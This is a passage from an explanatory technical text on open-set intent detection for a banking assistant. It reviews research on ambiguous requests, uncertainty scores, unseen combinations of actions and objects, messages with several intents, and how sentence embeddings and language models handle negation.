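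Checking both softmax probability and maximum logit fails when an ambiguous message has one supported meaning and one unsupported meaning. If the bank drops the forgotten PIN intent, "card" has logits of 5 and 0. Its softmax probability is 0.99 and its maximum logit is still 5, so the message passes both checks, although many customers who type "card" want help with a PIN. The logits hold no information about a meaning that has no class. A language model that works from a written list of intents at least has some general knowledge of what else a customer might want with a card.

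Sometimes other details in a request resolve the ambiguity. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) gives the example "From Paris to New York next Monday", which has no verb but whose cities and date suggest a travel request. The field's open challenges listed in the paper include requests with several intents and out-of-domain requests whose wording overlaps with supported ones.

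### An uncertainty score for text

Erlygin and Zaytsev (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems*, try to predict when an open-set text classifier will make one of three errors: accepting an unknown request, rejecting a known one, or accepting a known one under the wrong intent. They trace these errors to two sources. Gallery uncertainty arises when a request lies close to the boundary between two known classes or to the acceptance threshold. Embedding uncertainty arises when slang, noise or vague phrasing makes the request's embedding unreliable.

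Their method comes from face recognition. A network turns each text into a direction μ on a sphere and a concentration κ, which is low when the direction is unreliable. Together these define a probability distribution over points z on the sphere:

p(z | x) = C(κ) exp(κ μᵀz)

where C(κ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each known class has a distribution of the same form around its own centre, with one concentration for all classes. The method assumes that unknown classes are spread evenly over the sphere and gives them a total prior probability β. Bayes' rule then yields a probability for each known class and for "unknown".

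Suppose two intents have centres 40 degrees apart on a circle, the concentration is 10 and β is 0.5. A request halfway between the centres gets a probability of 0.405 for each intent and 0.19 for unknown. A request on the opposite side of the circle from the first centre gets practically 1 for unknown. These probabilities distinguish ambiguity from novelty. An obviously unknown request need not produce an uncertain decision, because the system can reject it with high confidence.

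The final score discards that distinction. Erlygin and Zaytsev compute one number from the probabilities of the known classes and another that mostly follows κ. A small network trained on validation data to predict errors combines the two. To test the score, they remove the most uncertain requests first and measure how quickly F1 improves on the rest. A result of 1 means the score removes errors as efficiently as possible, and 0 means it does no better than random removal. The table gives results for CLINC150 at three settings of the acceptance threshold.

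| Uncertainty score | 10% of unknowns accepted | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the acceptance threshold | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Gallery uncertainty only | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Embedding uncertainty only | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Both, merged | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The merged score is far better than the distance from the threshold at the strictest setting, but the two are level at the loosest, and the distance needs no training. The gallery score, which should detect requests that fall between two intents, never beats the distance on CLINC150. Either few errors there come from overlapping intents, or the score does not detect them.

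This is the most direct evidence on ambiguity in open-set text classification, but it is limited. CLINC150 gives every request one label and does not mark which requests are ambiguous, so the experiment can show that a score predicts errors but not that it identifies their cause. The bank needs to know the cause to choose between asking a question and declining. Testing whether a score identifies the cause would require requests that people had labelled as clear, ambiguous or new.

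### New requests from familiar parts

Suppose a bank's customers can combine 10 actions, such as cancel, raise and open, with 20 objects, such as a standing order or an overdraft. That makes 200 possible requests. If the bank supports 30, the other 170 are unknown, yet all of them can be made up entirely of words from supported requests. According to the familiarity hypothesis, a network recognises an unknown input by its lack of familiar features, but these unknown requests need not lack any individual feature.

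Suppose a familiarity score adds one number for a request's action and one for its object. A bank supports "cancel my standing order" and "raise my overdraft" but not "cancel my overdraft" or "raise my standing order". The supported pair and the unsupported pair contain the same two actions and two objects, so their total scores are equal. Any threshold that accepts both supported requests must therefore accept at least one unsupported request.

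The maximum logit is less limited because every intent has its own weights. If an intent's logit adds 3 for the right action and 3 for the right object, both supported requests get 6 and "cancel my overdraft" gets only 3. A threshold of 5 would reject it, provided the classifier has learned both parts of each intent.

Ordinary training often doesn't require a classifier to use both the action and the object. If each of the 20 objects appears somewhere among the 30 supported requests, at least 10 objects must appear in exactly one of them. For those objects, the noun alone identifies the intent. If "overdraft" is one of them, a classifier can ignore whether the customer wants to raise or cancel it and still classify every supported request correctly. Each of these 10 objects also has nine unsupported actions, so at least 90 of the 170 unsupported requests could get the same logit as a supported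 one. This is the same problem as with the network that didn't have to tell dogs from cats.

A system can recognise the parts of a request separately and then look up whether the bank supports the combination. Casanueva and colleagues' modules suit this approach. In their best method, a language model answers a yes/no question about each module, such as whether the customer wants to change something. With about 100 training requests, this method reached an F1 of 80 on banking, against 59 for the best classifier built on fixed sentence vectors. With about 1,900, the scores were 93 and 90.

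They argue that a model trained on "change" with "booking" and on "cancel" with "account" should also recognise "cancel" with "booking", but they did not test unseen combinations separately. If that works, the assistant can recognise "cancel my overdraft", find that the pair is not on its list of supported pairs, and tell the customer exactly what it cannot do. The list then determines what is in scope, as a description of the service does for a language model that reads it.

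### Several requests in one message

"Cancel my standing order and tell me my balance" may combine requests that never appeared together in training, but the bank supports both and should accept it. "Cancel my overdraft" is also a new combination, but the bank should reject it. A system cannot tell these cases apart by unfamiliarity alone, because the right answer depends on whether the customer has joined two complete requests or two fragments.

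Nandy (2026), in *Known Intents, New Combinations*, tested whether classifiers recognise new combinations of complete requests. He generated sentences for ten intents, such as playing music and cancelling a meeting. Of the 45 possible pairs, 27 appeared in training and 18 only in testing. Further tests changed the connecting words, added longer and noisier phrasing, used sentence patterns withheld from training, or joined three intents.

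His method, ClauseCompose, trains only on single requests. It splits a message at connecting phrases such as "and after that" and classifies each piece separately. The two comparison methods classify the whole message at once. The table shows the percentage of messages for which each method found exactly the right set of intents.

| Test | Small network, whole message | Small BERT, whole message | ClauseCompose |
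|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs seen in training | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.2 |
| New pairs | 81.4 | 91.5 | 95.7 |
| New pairs, new connecting words | 55.7 | 77.6 | 93.9 |
| New pairs, longer and noisier | 18.8 | 48.9 | 62.5 |
| New pairs, new sentence patterns | 15.5 | 11.0 | 49.8 |
| Three intents | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91.1 |

All the methods do well on familiar pairs, so a test that reuses those pairs does not show how the methods differ. The whole-message classifiers score zero in the last row because they first predict how many intents a message contains and never saw three in training. The results for new sentence patterns are more worrying. When Nandy gave ClauseCompose the correct splits, it reached 100% with new connecting words and with noisy phrasing, but only 49% with new patterns. Splitting therefore handles new combinations of intents but not unfamiliar wording.

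On a smaller set of 240 messages written by hand, ClauseCompose got 97.5% of new pairs right, while the two whole-message classifiers got 41% and 17%. The evidence is still modest, because most of the data came from templates and the splitting relies on a handwritten list of connecting phrases. No test included an unsupported request.

The hardest messages for a bank join a supported and an unsupported request, as in "What's my balance, and what is your mortgage rate?" Ouyang, Wu and colleagues defined the task of detecting whether a message that may contain several intents includes an unknown one in *Towards Multi-label Unknown Intent Detection* (2022). They argue that existing methods, which assume one intent per message, easily fail when known and unknown intents are mixed.

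*Multi-Intent Spoken Language Understanding* (2025) describes a common approach to detecting several intents in one message, which gives each intent a sigmoid probability and reports all those above 0.5. If three intents get probabilities of 0.83, 0.03 and 0.62, the system reports the first and third. When a message asks for an account balance and also asks an unsupported question about a mortgage, "check balance" might get 0.9 and the other intents almost nothing. DOC treats a message as unknown only if every intent is below its threshold, so the assistant reads out the balance and ignores the mortgage question.

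Rejecting messages by their distance from a known class can also fail when one message mixes two requests. Suppose the vector for a mixed message lies halfway between the balance requests, centred on (0, 4), and the mortgage question at (6, 0). It is then at (3, 2), which is 3.6 from the balance centre. A ball of radius 4 around that centre wrongly accepts the mortgage question along with the balance request, while a ball of radius 3 rejects both.

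The obvious remedy is to split the message and apply the rejection threshold to each piece. Nandy's results make this plausible but do not measure how well it works.

How often customers send such messages is also uncertain. *MIntRec2.0* (2024), a collection of dialogue from television series, assumes one intent per utterance. To check this, six annotators named up to three probable intents for each test utterance. Only 136 of the 3,230 utterances (4.2%) had a second intent, and none had a third. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) uses the same collection and gives each utterance one label, either a supported intent or out-of-scope.

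Lines from a script are poor evidence of what people type to a bank. But even a rate of 4.2% would mean 420 of the bank's 10,000 requests, nearly as many as the 500 unsupported requests in the earlier examples.

### One word that reverses a request

"Don't cancel my card" shares almost all its words with "cancel my card" and asks for the opposite. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?*, tested how sentence vectors represent such pairs. They took requests from three collections, including CLINC150 and the 77 banking intents, and had GPT-4 write negated versions and indirect ones, such as "I am really hungry" for ordering food. For each original request u, a model succeeds if

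distance(u, same intent) < distance(u, negation)

Four models usually placed a request closer to its negation than to another request with the same intent. The request with the same intent was closer in only 19% to 24% of cases when it was an ordinary request, and in 2% to 4% when it was indirect.

The test is deliberately harsh, because GPT-4 made the negations by editing the original requests and so kept most of their words. When Zhang and colleagues measured from the other request with the same intent instead, the models succeeded in 84% to 88% of cases. Given a choice between the ordinary intent name and a negated one, such as "do not order food", the models also matched 78% to 87% of negated requests to the negated name. Some of the test sentences are doubtful, since human judges thought that 9 of 59 negated requests still expressed the original intent.

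Negation is also hard for general sentence models. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that a widely used model, MPNet, gives "Global warming is real" a cosine similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" but only 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real". In a search test with pairs of queries that differ in negation, each with its own correct document, MPNet ranked the documents correctly for both queries 8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

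The model reached 41% after training on sentences that a language model had negated or hedged. Its average on 56 general tests fell only from 58.8 to 57.1, but its score on ordinary document search fell from 43 to 36.

The vectors contain some information about negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examines models that match images with text and finds that adding "not" to a concept moves its vector by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction. If the original and negated vectors both have length 1, the cosine distance between them is only about 0.05. A detector that accepts everything within 0.1 of "cancel my card" would therefore accept its negation.

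For a bank, mistaking "don't cancel my card" for "cancel my card" is worse than giving an account balance in reply to a football question. Zhang and colleagues observe that customers often use negation after a system has misunderstood them. Casanueva and colleagues label "Don't cancel it" with two modules, deny and cancel, so the classifier learns to recognise negation directly instead of treating it as a small shift in distance.

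A language model that works from a written scope may also mishandle negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly and inserted a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" The eight models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, with rates of 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5, both current commercial models. The six open models that the researchers analysed further repeated their original answer more often when their confidence in it had been higher.

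Few people would ask questions this strange, whereas "don't cancel my card" is an ordinary sentence, so the figures probably exaggerate the risk for a bank. Neither Yoon and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues measured how many negated requests a detector with a fixed threshold accepts, so direct evidence is lacking.

### Whether images have the same trouble

A defender of the image methods could argue that photographs can also be ambiguous, nested or compound. Scheirer and colleagues already wrote of known objects among "myriad unknown objects, combinations, and configurations". ImageNet's classes form a tree, so they are nested. OpenMax rejected a photograph of a lizard beside a jeep, much as a detector might reject a message with two requests. The unknown bird species in the Semantic Shift Benchmark shared most of their visible features with known species, as "cancel my overdraft" shares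 its parts with supported requests.

Ambiguity and nesting in short text requests differ mostly in degree from the same problems in images. A blurred photograph can fit two classes, just as the word "card" can. Ambiguity is more common in short requests because a customer may type only one word, whereas a photograph contains thousands of pixels. It is also easier to resolve, because the assistant can ask the customer what they meant.

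Compound messages are harder to split than photographs with several objects. Cropping was enough to separate the lizard from the jeep, but splitting "cancel my card and my standing order" at "and" leaves "my standing order" without a verb, so the assistant has to parse the sentence before dividing it.

Two difficulties seem more specific to language. The labels in the image collections mostly name things, whereas an intent names an action on a thing, so a fixed list of intents leaves out many ordinary combinations of familiar words. Negation also has no close counterpart in photographs. A request to cancel a card can differ by a single word from a request to leave it alone, whereas pictures with and without a dog look noticeably different.
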